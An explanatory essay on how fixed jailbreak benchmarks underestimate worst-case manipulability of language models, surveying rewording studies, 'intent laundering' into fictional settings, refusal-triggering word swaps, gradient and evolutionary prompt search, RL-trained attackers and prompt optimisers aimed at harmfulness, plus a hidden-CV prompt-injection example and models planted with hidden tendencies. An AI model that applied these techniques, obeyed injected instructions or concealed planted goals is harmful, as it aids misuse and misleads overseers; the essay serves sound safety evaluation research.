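# Why hand-written test prompts can underestimate how easily AI models are manipulated

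## What a fixed set of test prompts measures

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. The companies that build these models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or malware, and then test whether the training worked. Many of these tests use a fixed prompt suite, a list of prompts that people write in advance and send unchanged to every model. The result is the percentage of prompts on which the model misbehaved. Red-teaming is a broader term for testing a system by trying to make it misbehave, with or without a list.

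Critics of fixed suites argue that this percentage is too low because people who want to manipulate a model can rephrase, retry and learn from its refusals. Their argument depends on the difference between the average failure rate over a list of prompts and the highest rate an attacker could reach.

### From request to rate

Two benchmarks from 2024 show how such a test works. The models they covered are long out of date, but research still builds on both, including *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026).

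Building a fixed test set starts with choosing the requests. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, started from the usage policies of four AI companies and wrote 510 "behaviours" that most people would not want a public model to exhibit. They removed or altered requests that many people would make for innocent reasons, and ensured that a good part of the list asked for more than a search engine supplies. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, collected 100 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request for a business plan for a fake charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that misused donations. The harmless requests show whether a model that resists attacks also refuses too much. Llama-2, a Meta model that withstood most of the attacks in the benchmark, refused more than 60% of them.

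Each request is usually worded in only one way. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, describe this wording as a standard English phrasing that testers assume represents the intent in general.

When a language model answers, it normally chooses each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. HarmBench and JailbreakBench switch this randomness off, so each prompt gets one repeatable answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that the limit on reply length could change the measured rate by up to 30% under older scoring methods, so they fixed the limit at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

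A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether each answer counts as a failure. HarmBench counts even unsuccessful attempts at a harmful task, such as broken malware, as failures because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure refusal separately from competence. JailbreakBench compared six judges with the majority view of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. A program that looks for stock phrases of refusal agreed with the experts in 56% of cases and flagged 64% of the acceptable answers as harmful. Llama-3-70B, the model that JailbreakBench adopted as its judge, agreed with them in 90.7% of cases.

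The last step is to calculate the attack success rate, which is the number of prompts the judge counts as failures divided by the number of prompts sent. Some studies allow several attempts per request and count the request as a success if any attempt succeeds, which is the formula Nguyen and colleagues set out.

The two benchmarks fix the requests but not the prompts. HarmBench comes with 18 attack methods that turn a request into a prompt. One sends the request unchanged, and another uses jailbreaks that people wrote earlier. If only those two are used, HarmBench is a fixed set of test prompts, but most of the other methods search for a prompt that works. A HarmBench score therefore means little unless the attack method is known. Mazeika and colleagues tested 33 models and found that none resisted every method and that no method worked on every model.

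### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and hidden behaviours

People use "vulnerable to manipulation" for three different failures. The first is a jailbreak, a user's prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classes jailbreaks as a kind of direct prompting attack. It lists "misuse enablement", which means getting around the restrictions on a model's output, as one aim of such attacks.

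In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, to divert it from its user's task. The user is often the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of text, and nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between them. A test for this failure has to plant the instruction in a document or web page, and the judge often has to check what the model did with its tools as well as what it wrote.

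A hidden behaviour is a tendency that a model has but does not reveal under ordinary questioning, and it can exist without an attacker. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem using 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 such tendencies, including excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation and a secret geopolitical loyalty. The models do not reveal these tendencies when asked directly, so a set of direct questions would miss them.

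### The average and the worst case

Write *p(x)* for the elicitation probability of a prompt *x*: the chance that one sampled response to *x* shows the unwanted behaviour. A suite of *n* prompts estimates an average,

average = ( *p(x₁)* + *p(x₂)* + … + *p(xₙ)* ) / *n*.

An attacker has no interest in the average and needs only a prompt that works. Which prompts are open to the attacker depends on the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they can see and how much they can spend. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat every attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which the threat model has to define. If *A* is the set of all prompts that the threat model allows for a given request, then

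worst case = the maximum of *p(x)* over all *x* in *A*.

For a set of requests, the worst-case vulnerability is the average of this maximum across all the requests. As long as every prompt on a test list belongs to *A*, the average value over the list can't exceed the highest value on it, which can't exceed the worst case. Chao and colleagues define jailbreaking as a search through all sequences of tokens, of any length, for one whose response the judge counts as a success. When *A* is that large, any list of prompts covers only a tiny fraction of it.

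A single request might have five wordings, with failure chances of 0, 0, 0.05, 0.6 and 0, where the first is the standard wording. A suite that uses only the standard wording scores 0, even after a thousand repetitions. The average over all five is 0.13. If the threat model allows only these five wordings, the worst case is 0.6. A tester who sends each wording once still has a 38% chance (0.95 × 0.4) of seeing no failure. If a sixth wording that nobody thought of has a failure chance of 0.9, it changes none of the numbers the tester can compute.

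Real models show gaps of this kind. In *JailbreakBench*, a popular hand-written jailbreak template failed on all 100 harmful requests against Llama-2. The strongest attack, which combined a prompt template with a random search over additions to it, succeeded on 90 of them. Against GPT-4, the template succeeded on 0% and the strongest attack on 78%. Against Vicuna, a weakly protected model, the rates were 90% and 89%, so the gap disappears where the hand-written template already works.

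Current models refuse far more, but fixed prompts still underestimate how often adaptive attacks succeed. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. On two of them, it also tried static templates, which disguise or reframe every request in the same way. The templates succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. The strongest adaptive search, in which another model rewrites the prompt in response to the target's replies, succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of the requests, and on 8.8% with the third model, Fable 5.1. The template and search rates aren't directly comparable, because each request went through six templates but only one search. But even if every template success had been on a different request, the templates would have succeeded on only about 1.0% and 0.2%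 of the requests.

### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers had encountered this problem earlier with image classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to pictures. An adversarial example is a picture changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier label it wrongly. The usual way to make one is to compute the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, take a small step in that direction and repeat. By 2018, designers of new defences routinely tested them against such attacks, and many defences appeared to withstand them.

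*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient, some on purpose and some by accident, for instance through random changes to the picture or a processing step with no usable slope. Misleading pictures still existed, but the standard attack could not find them. The researchers therefore fitted their attacks to the defences. When computing the gradient, they replaced steps that had no slope with a smooth approximation, and they averaged over the randomness in random defences. These attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. One of the six resized and padded each picture at random. Its classifier still got 32.8% of the pictures right under its designers' own strongest attack, but none under the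 fitted attack.

The remaining two defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their reported robustness. The episode therefore shows that a weak test cannot distinguish a real defence from an apparent one, not that every defence fails. The designers had mostly used attacks that compute a new image for each classifier, which is a harder test than a fixed list, and even those attacks had missed the weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to language models, where defences are now commonly tested by reusing a fixed set of old jailbreaks.

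Athalye and colleagues also point out that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. This asymmetry holds for both kinds of system. A high score on a fixed suite is therefore strong evidence of a weakness, if the judge has scored the responses correctly, but a low score is weak evidence of safety.

### When a low score is no error

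People fix a list of prompts so that tests can be compared and repeated. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different test set-ups in the earlier literature on automated red-teaming, so nobody could tell which attack or model had done better. Chao and colleagues criticized studies that withheld their prompts or relied on commercial models that kept changing. When everyone uses the same list, different prompts can't explain a difference in scores, although comparing two attack success rates takes more than a shared list. A developer can also rerun the list after every update, and a rise in the score from 1% to 4% shows that something has changed, even if the list doesn't reveal the worst case.

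A fixed set of prompts can stop being useful even for comparing models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) points out that once models pass nearly every item, or fail nearly every one, the scores no longer separate them. It gives the example of two models that scored 91.3% and 90.4% on a test of scientific knowledge but were more than 20 points apart on a harder version. Similarly, two models that refuse everything on an old list of harmful requests look equally safe, even though one may be much easier to jailbreak.

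Sometimes the average is the right measure. A company may want to know how often people who aren't trying to get around the model's safeguards receive a harmful answer. If the test prompts resemble what those people ask, a low score is accurate. Most lists of harmful requests don't resemble ordinary traffic, but that is a separate problem. A fixed set of prompts can also measure the worst case directly when the attacker has few choices. If a model sits behind a form with a dozen fixed options, for example, a tester can try each one many times. A score of 1% is an underestimate only when someone uses it to estimate what a determined person could get out of the model.

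### Six claims to test separately

The statement that hand-written prompts underestimate how easily models are manipulated combines six claims. Any of them can be true of a model while the others are false, and testing them requires different experiments.

1. One wording is too few. To test this, hold the request fixed, vary the phrasing, and see whether requests that the model refused in the standard wording now succeed.

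2. Nobody searched. A list contains the prompts that its writers happened to think of, and a person or program that tries many candidates and keeps the best may find a better one. The test is to give a search method the same requests and the same judge.

3. The developer has tuned the target to known attacks. Published jailbreaks can find their way into training data and filters. The team behind *JailbreakBench* thought it likely that OpenAI had patched the popular template, which worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna and on none to the GPT models. If so, new attacks that someone develops against the particular model should do much better than old ones.

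4. The tester drew too few samples. One reply per prompt gives a very coarse estimate of *p(x)*, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that a single refusal can conceal unsafe answers that appear when the same request goes in again. Repetition settles the matter, at the price of more computing.

5. Some behaviour is hidden. Here the tester may not know what to ask about. Models with a planted tendency, like those that Sheshadri and colleagues built, make the claim testable, because the experimenters know the right answer and can check which methods of questioning reach it.

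6. The model may recognise the test. In that case *p(x)* itself is lower during the evaluation than in use, and neither more prompts nor more samples of the same kind will close the gap. Testing this means varying how much the situation looks like an evaluation while the request stays the same.

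## How the wording of a request changes the result

A fixed list of test prompts can miss failures even when nobody is attacking the model, because people ask for the same thing in different words. Testing this requires rewording a request without changing what the person wants, which is difficult.

### One request in five wordings

Zhou and colleagues started with 370 harmful requests from HarmBench and from AdvBench, a 2023 list of 520 requests that many later test sets draw on. The requests concern physical harm, cyber-abuse, fraud and violent crime. Besides the standard English wording, each request has four others:

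- a paraphrase, which comes from machine-translating the request into a distant language, such as Japanese, and back again
- a Chinese translation
- a mixture of the two languages, with Chinese noun phrases in an English sentence
- an indirect version, which turns the request into a hypothetical or roundabout question

Language models often refuse to rephrase harmful requests, so Zhou and colleagues used machine translation, which never refuses, for every version except the indirect one, which they generated with DeepSeek-V3. They prepared all the wordings in advance and sent the same text to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. If each model had reworded the requests itself, the results would have reflected its skill at rewording as well as its safety. They also turned off random word choice and cut replies off at 256 tokens.

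The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which comes from a different company than any of the five models. It labelled each reply for whether the model had refused and whether the reply contained anything of practical use for the harmful purpose. One person then labelled 185 replies without seeing the judge's labels. Their labels for useful harmful content had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figure was 0.92 for English and just over 0.8 for Chinese and for mixed text, so errors in reading Chinese are unlikely to explain the results. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the first less closely (0.67) on a sample of 250 replies.

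### The union of failures

Write *y(r, w)* = 1 if the judge found the reply to request *r* in wording *w* unsafe, and 0 if it did not. The failure rate for one wording is the average of *y* over all the requests. The highest of these rates belongs to the worst single wording:

worst single wording = the maximum over *w* of ( the average over *r* of *y(r, w)* ).

The union reverses the order. It first checks whether a request failed in at least one wording, then calculates the share of requests that did:

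union = the average over *r* of ( the maximum over *w* of *y(r, w)* ).

Suppose a list has ten requests, each written in three wordings. A model fails on requests 1 and 2 in wording A, on 2 and 3 in wording B, and on 4 in wording C. The failure rates are 20%, 20% and 10%, so the worst single wording gives 20%. But four different requests fail in at least one wording, so the union is 40%. The union estimates the worst-case vulnerability to someone who can use only these three wordings.

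The table shows the results as percentages. A request is "newly unsafe" if the model responded safely to the standard wording but unsafely to at least one other. The last column shows the share of a separate set of harmless requests that the model answered in the standard wording but refused in at least one other.

| Model | Standard wording | Worst single wording | Union | Newly unsafe | Harmless, newly refused |
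|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

The share of requests that failed in at least one of the five wordings exceeds the failure rate of the worst single wording by between 3.3 points (GPT-4o-mini) and 12.9 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro). It can never be lower than that rate, so only the size of the gap is informative. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, different requests failed in different wordings, and almost twice as many failed in at least one wording as in the standard one. A tester who compared only the five totals would miss this and conclude that rewording made the model safer, if anything, because the standard wording had the highest failure rate.

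Zhou and colleagues also calculated that a tester using just one of the five wordings, chosen at random, would find 53% of the failing requests on average, while a tester using three would find 85%. These percentages apply only to this set of five, since a sixth wording could reveal failures that all the others missed.

### Chance, changed meaning and shared methods

Asking five times gives a model five chances to fail, so the extra failures might come from repetition rather than wording. To check this, Zhou and colleagues sent each request five times in its standard wording to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, with random word choice switched off. The replies still varied, and 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed from one another, but the judge's verdict didn't change on any of the 370 requests. So in these two models, the newly unsafe replies come from the rewording. The researchers did not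 run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has by far the largest gap. With random word choice switched on, as in ordinary use, repetition also adds failures.

A rewording might also change what the request asks for. The judge found that the paraphrases, translations and mixed versions preserved the intent in 92% to 94% of cases, but the indirect versions did so in only 82.4%, because some had turned into abstract questions. Excluding requests whose intent changed lowers the union for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 27.8% to 25.9% and doesn't change it for GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3. But the same judge rated both intent and safety, so the same weakness could affect both ratings.

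All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The set of wordings is also narrow, because three of the four new ones depend on the same machine-translation method. Failures overlap substantially across the wordings. If they had been independent, the combined failure rates would have been between 26% and 58%, but the highest was 27.8%. The indirect version doesn't use machine translation, and on its own it added 4.1 percentage points to the standard wording's rate for GPT-4o-mini, 4.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1 for DeepSeek-V3. The effect therefore isn't only a by-product of translation, but this experiment can't show how large it would be with more varied wordings.

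### Rewordings that make a model safer

No wording was the most dangerous for every model. Zhou and colleagues ran 20 tests, comparing each of the four rewordings with the standard wording in each of the five models. Each test checked whether switches between safe and unsafe went in one direction more often than chance would explain. Only six tests found a significant difference, and in five of those the rewording lowered the failure rate. For example, the indirect version reduced DeepSeek-V3's rate from 18.9% to 6.8%, though part of that drop may come from requests that had lost their harmful meaning. The one significant increase was for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where 24 requests became unsafe and two became safe. Because few requests switched in either direction, the tests could detect only lopsided changes and may have missed smaller effects.

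A lower refusal rate didn't always come with more harmful answers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the requests in Chinese, its refusal rate fell from 71.4% to 58.6%, but its rate of unsafe answers also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%. At least a third of its replies to the Chinese requests therefore neither refused nor gave useful help. The 256-token limit may have cut some of them off before the useful part. A tester who counted only refusals would have called the Chinese version more dangerous, even though it produced fewer unsafe answers.

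Rewording also led models to refuse harmless requests that they had answered before. Zhou and colleagues ran the same procedure on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Between 6% and 18% of these prompts went from answered to refused in at least one new wording, while 5.4% to 13.0% of the harmful requests went from a safe response to an unsafe one. The two sets cover different topics, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that rewording makes a model's behaviour less predictable in general, and that testing a single wording also underestimates how often models refuse harmless requests.

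Other work supports this. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built about 10,000 prompts from 2,000 borderline but harmless requests and their paraphrases, and found that some models accepted one phrasing and refused a near-identical one. Their evidence is weaker because most of the models were older and a program detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, which did badly in JailbreakBench's comparison of judges. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports a similar problem with encoded requests. Four models looked almost equally safe on harmful ones but differed widely in how they handled harmless ones. A model that refuses anything unusual can get a good safety score without recognising harm, so any test of reworded requests also needs harmless requests in the same form.

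### Removing the alarming words

Zhou and colleagues mostly left the harmful purpose of a request obvious. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, argue that this openness is the problem with standard test lists. They found that phrases such as "without getting caught" and "step-by-step" recur often in AdvBench and HarmBench, though people with bad intentions would rarely announce them. More than 45% of AdvBench's items are also near-duplicates at a strict similarity threshold, so a model is credited several times for refusing nearly the same request.

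To test how much refusals depend on alarming words, Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request, using eight examples as a guide. The model replaced alarming words with neutral or descriptive ones and moved the people and institutions in the request into an invented setting, such as a game world. The aim was to keep the harmful purpose and all the relevant details, but to imply the purpose instead of stating it.

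The researchers removed near-duplicates and sent the original and rewritten requests to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Grok 4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2. They repeated the test with StrongREJECT, a list that wasn't used to design the method, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4. The table gives the average attack success rate across the ten models, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

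| List | Requests | Original wording | After one rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% (0–17.9%) | 87.5% (79.7–95.7%) |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.6% (0.5–36.0%) | 79.1% (70.5–89.0%) |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% (0–20.5%) | 88.1% (74.0–96.5%) |

Rates rose for every model on every list. On AdvBench, for instance, Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 1.9% to 82.6%. When GPT-5.1 could also revise its failed attempts, the final rates reached 90% to 100%, but by then the method had become a search for prompts that work.

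Golchin and Wetter conclude that models refuse largely because of alarming language, and that the lists therefore overestimate safety. The results support the conclusion about safety better than the one about language. The rewriting changed both the words and the setting, so nobody can tell from these figures how much each contributed. Testing every request in neutral words with a real-world setting, and in the alarming words with a game setting, would help separate the two effects.

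### Whether fiction preserves the harm

The size of the rise also depends on whether an answer about an invented world still helps someone do harm in the real one. Golchin and Wetter therefore counted an attack as successful only if the answer was unsafe and practical, both judged against the original request. GPT-5.1 rated each quality on a five-point scale. Between 98% and 100% of the answers it rated unsafe also passed as practical, so the second requirement excluded almost none of them.

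One reason may be the low threshold for success. The middle grade for practicality counts as a success, even though it covers answers that need "noticeable interpretation or restructuring" and aren't immediately usable. GPT-5.1, the judge, also wrote the rewritten requests, so it is less independent than the judge in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

Three human experts checked 100 of the answers. GPT-5.1 agreed with their majority on 94% for practicality and 90% for safety, which suggests the ratings are reliable overall. But pairs of experts agreed on practicality only 77.3% of the time on average. With three experts and two possible labels, this means one expert dissented on 34 of the 100 answers, so whether an answer set in a game is usable is often a matter of opinion.

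The type of harm probably matters too. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 described an illegal workshop for stolen cars as part of a fictional scenario. Golchin and Wetter match its advice on recruitment, lookouts and division of labour to real criminal practice, and such advice is almost as useful when someone changes the names. Fictional answers would be harder to apply to real harm that depends on exact quantities or working code. The average rates don't distinguish between these two types of harm.

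GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of Zhou and colleagues' indirect versions of requests, but to 89.0% of Golchin and Wetter's fictional versions of HarmBench requests. Wording alone can't account for this gap, because the experiments used overlapping sources of requests but differed in almost everything else. Golchin and Wetter allowed replies of up to 4,096 tokens instead of 256, used rewritings designed to draw out usable detail, and accepted answers that needed adapting.

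Other ways of scoring could produce different totals. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) proposes comparing each answer with the original question and a reference answer, and not counting harmful-looking text if it strays too far from both. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) scores separately whether an answer makes a harmful act seem legitimate and whether it enables the act. Its exemptions for narrative don't apply to child sexual exploitation. Judges disagree most about such borderline answers. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), different judges' scores correlated at only 0.356 for harmful compliance and at 0.990 for over-refusal.

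Rewording a request also raises the question of whether it is still the same request. HarmBench's requests were chosen to have few innocent uses, but a game designer might well send a version about rival guilds in a game, and a model that refused it would be refusing an innocent person. That is a real drawback for a developer deciding what the model should refuse. But how innocent the request looks doesn't affect an estimate of what an attacker could obtain, as long as the answer contains the same help.

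### The effect of single words

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, changed the words of requests without inventing a setting. In each prompt, they replaced the word that did most to trigger refusal with a synonym that had no harmful associations. They tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On harmful requests that a model had refused, the refusal rate fell by 8 to 23 points, but a safety classifier's measure of how harmful the answers were rose by at most 4 points.

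On harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, the same kind of swap lowered refusal rates by 5 to 29 points, while replacing a neutral word lowered them by at most 5. These results confirm that models react to alarming words themselves. But the effect is much smaller than the rise of roughly 70 to 85 points in *Intent Laundering*, which suggests that the fictional setting and more elaborate rewriting caused much of that rise. This comparison is only an indication, because the models differ. Zhang and colleagues also found that a quarter of the harmful requests had no suitable synonym for the alarming word, because it named the thing the person was asking about.

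### What openly alarming lists can measure

Some newer models handle less explicit requests well. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic generated 70,000 harmful prompts in 14 policy areas and reworded them to make the bad intent less obvious. Opus 4.6 gave a harmless response to 99.2% of them, and the other three Claude models in the test scored between 98.4% and 99.3%. These rates were only slightly lower than on the 6,000 hand-written prompts of the standard test. The test also included 70,000 harmless prompts, many with long justifications. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of these because it tended to treat elaborate explanations as a pretence, while Opus 4.6 refused 0.04%.

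This is strong evidence that models can look past wording, at least in single English prompts. It doesn't refute *Intent Laundering*, because the harmful example Anthropic published keeps its real-world setting and its purpose is still fairly easy to recognise. Later models also may not do as well. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

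The two main studies call for different changes to test lists. Zhou and colleagues show that even an openly harmful request needs more than one wording, and they suggest about three. Golchin and Wetter show that testers can learn from a low score on openly alarming requests how a model treats people who announce their purpose, but very little about how it treats people who hide it. More careful writing may not be enough to fix this. Zhang and colleagues picked 24 words they expected to reassure a model, including educational and professional terms, and added them to prompts for the small model Qwen3.5-4B. No group of these words lowered refusal. A scan of 71,583 words then found words for writing styles, such as "poetic", which were not among the 24. Adding one of those to a harmful request reduced refusal by 19 points on average.

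## Automated search for prompts that succeed

After their own guesses failed, Zhang and colleagues scanned a large vocabulary and found words that lowered refusal. Automated red-teaming searches for whole prompts in a similar way. A program tries many candidates, keeps the ones that come closest to succeeding, and builds new ones from them.

### The search loop

Nasr and colleagues describe a loop that underlies most attacks of this kind:

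1. Propose one or more candidate prompts.
2. Score each candidate by sending it to the target and rating the reply.
3. Select the candidates with the best scores.
4. Update the proposer so that the next candidates build on what worked.

The loop repeats until a prompt succeeds or the attack budget (the attempts, computing or money the attacker may use) runs out. A person who keeps rewording a refused request follows the same steps. Scores usually need to be finer than pass or fail. If the target refuses the first hundred candidates, a pass-or-fail score is the same for all of them and gives the program no basis for choosing among them.

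Which method an attacker can use depends on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. One with less access may see the probability of each possible next word, or only the finished reply.

A program that sends a thousand prompts will find more failures than one that sends ten, even if it learns nothing from the results. To measure what learning adds, researchers have to keep the number of attempts equal. In *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI study, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave an attacking model either a number of independent attempts or the same number in sequence, where it could see the results of earlier attempts. The sequential attempts succeeded more often, especially when the number of attempts was large. *Red-TTT* (2026) updated the attacking model's parameters during each attack and solved some cases that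 an unchanging attacker could not solve in the same number of attempts.

### The first automated searches

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write half a million questions for a chatbot. A classifier judged 3.7% of the replies, or 18,444, offensive. The researchers then used the questions that drew those replies to improve the question-writing model, first as examples in its prompt and then as training data. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for drawing offensive replies.

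Reinforcement learning raised the success rate to over 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible" because the question-writing model repeatedly exploited one weakness. A stronger penalty for departing from its earlier writing style kept the questions more varied but lowered the success rate. This trade-off still matters because developers need to know about many different weaknesses to fix a model.

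*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted the gradient method from image classifiers to chatbots. A token cannot be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can, only swapped for another token, so the search uses the gradient to shortlist promising swaps in a short string attached to the request. It then tests a sample of these swaps and keeps the one that most increases the probability that the reply begins by agreeing. The resulting string often looks like nonsense to a person.

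### What each method needs and costs

Gradient-guided search requires access to the model's parameters and a lot of computing. Nasr and colleagues say it usually takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for one 20-token string. Even with that many queries, they consider the method unreliable because small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared how much computation three attacks needed against ten small open models. One used gradient-guided search, one had another language model refine the prompt after each reply, and one picked at random from eight known templates. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, gradient search needed about 400 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate. Refinement needed 39 trillion and the templates 23 trillion. After ten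 steps, the success rate was 73% for gradient search, 97% for refinement and 94% for the templates.

Gradient search usually runs for 500 steps rather than ten, so these success rates probably understate what it can do. An attacker without access to a model's parameters can run the search on an open model and try the resulting string on the target model, but this worked on only 15% of requests when Ehghaghi and colleagues tried it on Qwen3 8B.

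Evolutionary search works with ordinary text and needs only the target's replies and a way to score them. It keeps a pool of prompts, and in the version that Nasr and colleagues used, an attacking language model suggests changes to them. Most of the cost is fees for calling the attacking model, the target and the judge that scores the replies. The search can stall if the attacking model stops producing new kinds of prompts or refuses to write harmful ones.

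Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself. This takes more computing at the start, but the trained attacker can then work on many targets. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, its automated attacker, with about as much computing as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. When trained against a single defending model, early versions of GPT-Red often settled on a narrow set of strategies, a problem Perez and colleagues also saw in 2022. Training against many different defenders made the attacks more varied.

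Nasr and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that expert humans routinely outperformed automated attacks. By July 2026 this was no longer true of every task. Wallace and colleagues tested attacks on GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and better when it could try attacks on the target first. GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

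### A prompt optimiser aimed at safety

Developers already use search to improve prompts for ordinary work. They give a prompt optimiser sample tasks and a measure of success, and the program searches for an instruction that raises the score. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) used three optimisers from DSPy, a public programming framework, but made harmfulness the measure of success.

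The optimisers changed the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that a developer places before a conversation. Write *s* for this instruction, *x* for a harmful request, *M(s, x)* for the model's reply and *J* for the judge's danger score, from 0 for a clear refusal to 1 for detailed help with serious harm. The search looks for the *s* that gives the

maximum over *s* of ( the average over *x* of *J(x, M(s, x))* ).

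Shamsi and colleagues started from a one-line instruction to always answer the question. They ran the search on 150 requests, half from each of two public sets, JailbreakBench and HarmfulQA, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The three optimisers were MIPROv2, GEPA and SIMBA. GEPA used Gemini 2.5 Pro to review the results, and SIMBA worked through batches of 16 requests for at most four steps. The table shows the mean danger scores.

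| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen 3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting instruction | 0.046 | 0.215 | 0.090 | 0.645 |
| After MIPROv2 | 0.103 | 0.581 | 0.746 | 0.704 |
| After GEPA | 0.236 | 0.469 | 0.477 | 0.734 |
| After SIMBA | 0.347 | 0.623 | 0.792 | 0.774 |

Every search raised the score on every model. Qwen 3 8B looked far safer than Llama 4 Maverick with the starting instruction, but less safe than Maverick after SIMBA. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed least, mainly because it had already given dangerous answers under the starting instruction. SIMBA raised the score most on all four models, while GEPA and MIPROv2 each came second on two. The optimisers ran with different settings, so the table doesn't show which is strongest in general.

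These scores aren't attack success rates. A mean of 0.35 could come from a model that gives fully dangerous answers to 35% of requests and refuses the rest, or from one that gives a borderline answer every time.

The search also looks for one instruction that works across all the requests, while an attacker can use a different one for each. Even if the search found the best single instruction, it could therefore underestimate the worst case, just as the worst single wording can cause fewer requests to fail than the number that fail under at least one wording.

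### How far the optimiser results can be trusted

Many attackers can't use this method because they can't set the system prompt. People who use a chatbot through its website usually can't, but companies that build products on a model often can, as can anyone who runs Qwen or Llama on their own hardware. Some AI companies also train models to give system prompts priority over users' messages, so an instruction that works in the system prompt may fail when a user types it. The results therefore apply better to a dishonest developer than to an ordinary user.

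The judge is another weak point. GPT-5.1 supplied both the score that the optimisers tried to raise and the score that Shamsi and colleagues reported, so any consistent error in its judgement could steer the search and inflate the result. The researchers chose a judge from a different family than the four targets, and they agreed with its scores on 25 replies they reviewed by hand. But even if the judge was right about all 25, its true error rate could be as high as about 11% (at 95% confidence). The 25 replies also average fewer than two for each of the 16 combinations of model and instruction.

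Shamsi and colleagues may not have tested the optimised instructions on new requests. They call the 150 requests a training set and report averages over an "evaluation set", but they don't say whether they kept the second set out of the search. If the sets overlap, the scores come from requests already used in the search, and scores on new requests might be lower. The results would still be evidence of a weakness on those 150 requests, but not of a general one.

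The study also used only one random seed and didn't test an equal number of unguided instructions, so it can't show how much of the rise came from learning. But the published examples show clear refusals turning into detailed harmful answers, and the largest increases are too big for occasional scoring errors to explain. The study is good evidence that an ordinary optimiser can undo much of a model's refusal training through the system prompt, though its exact figures are less dependable.

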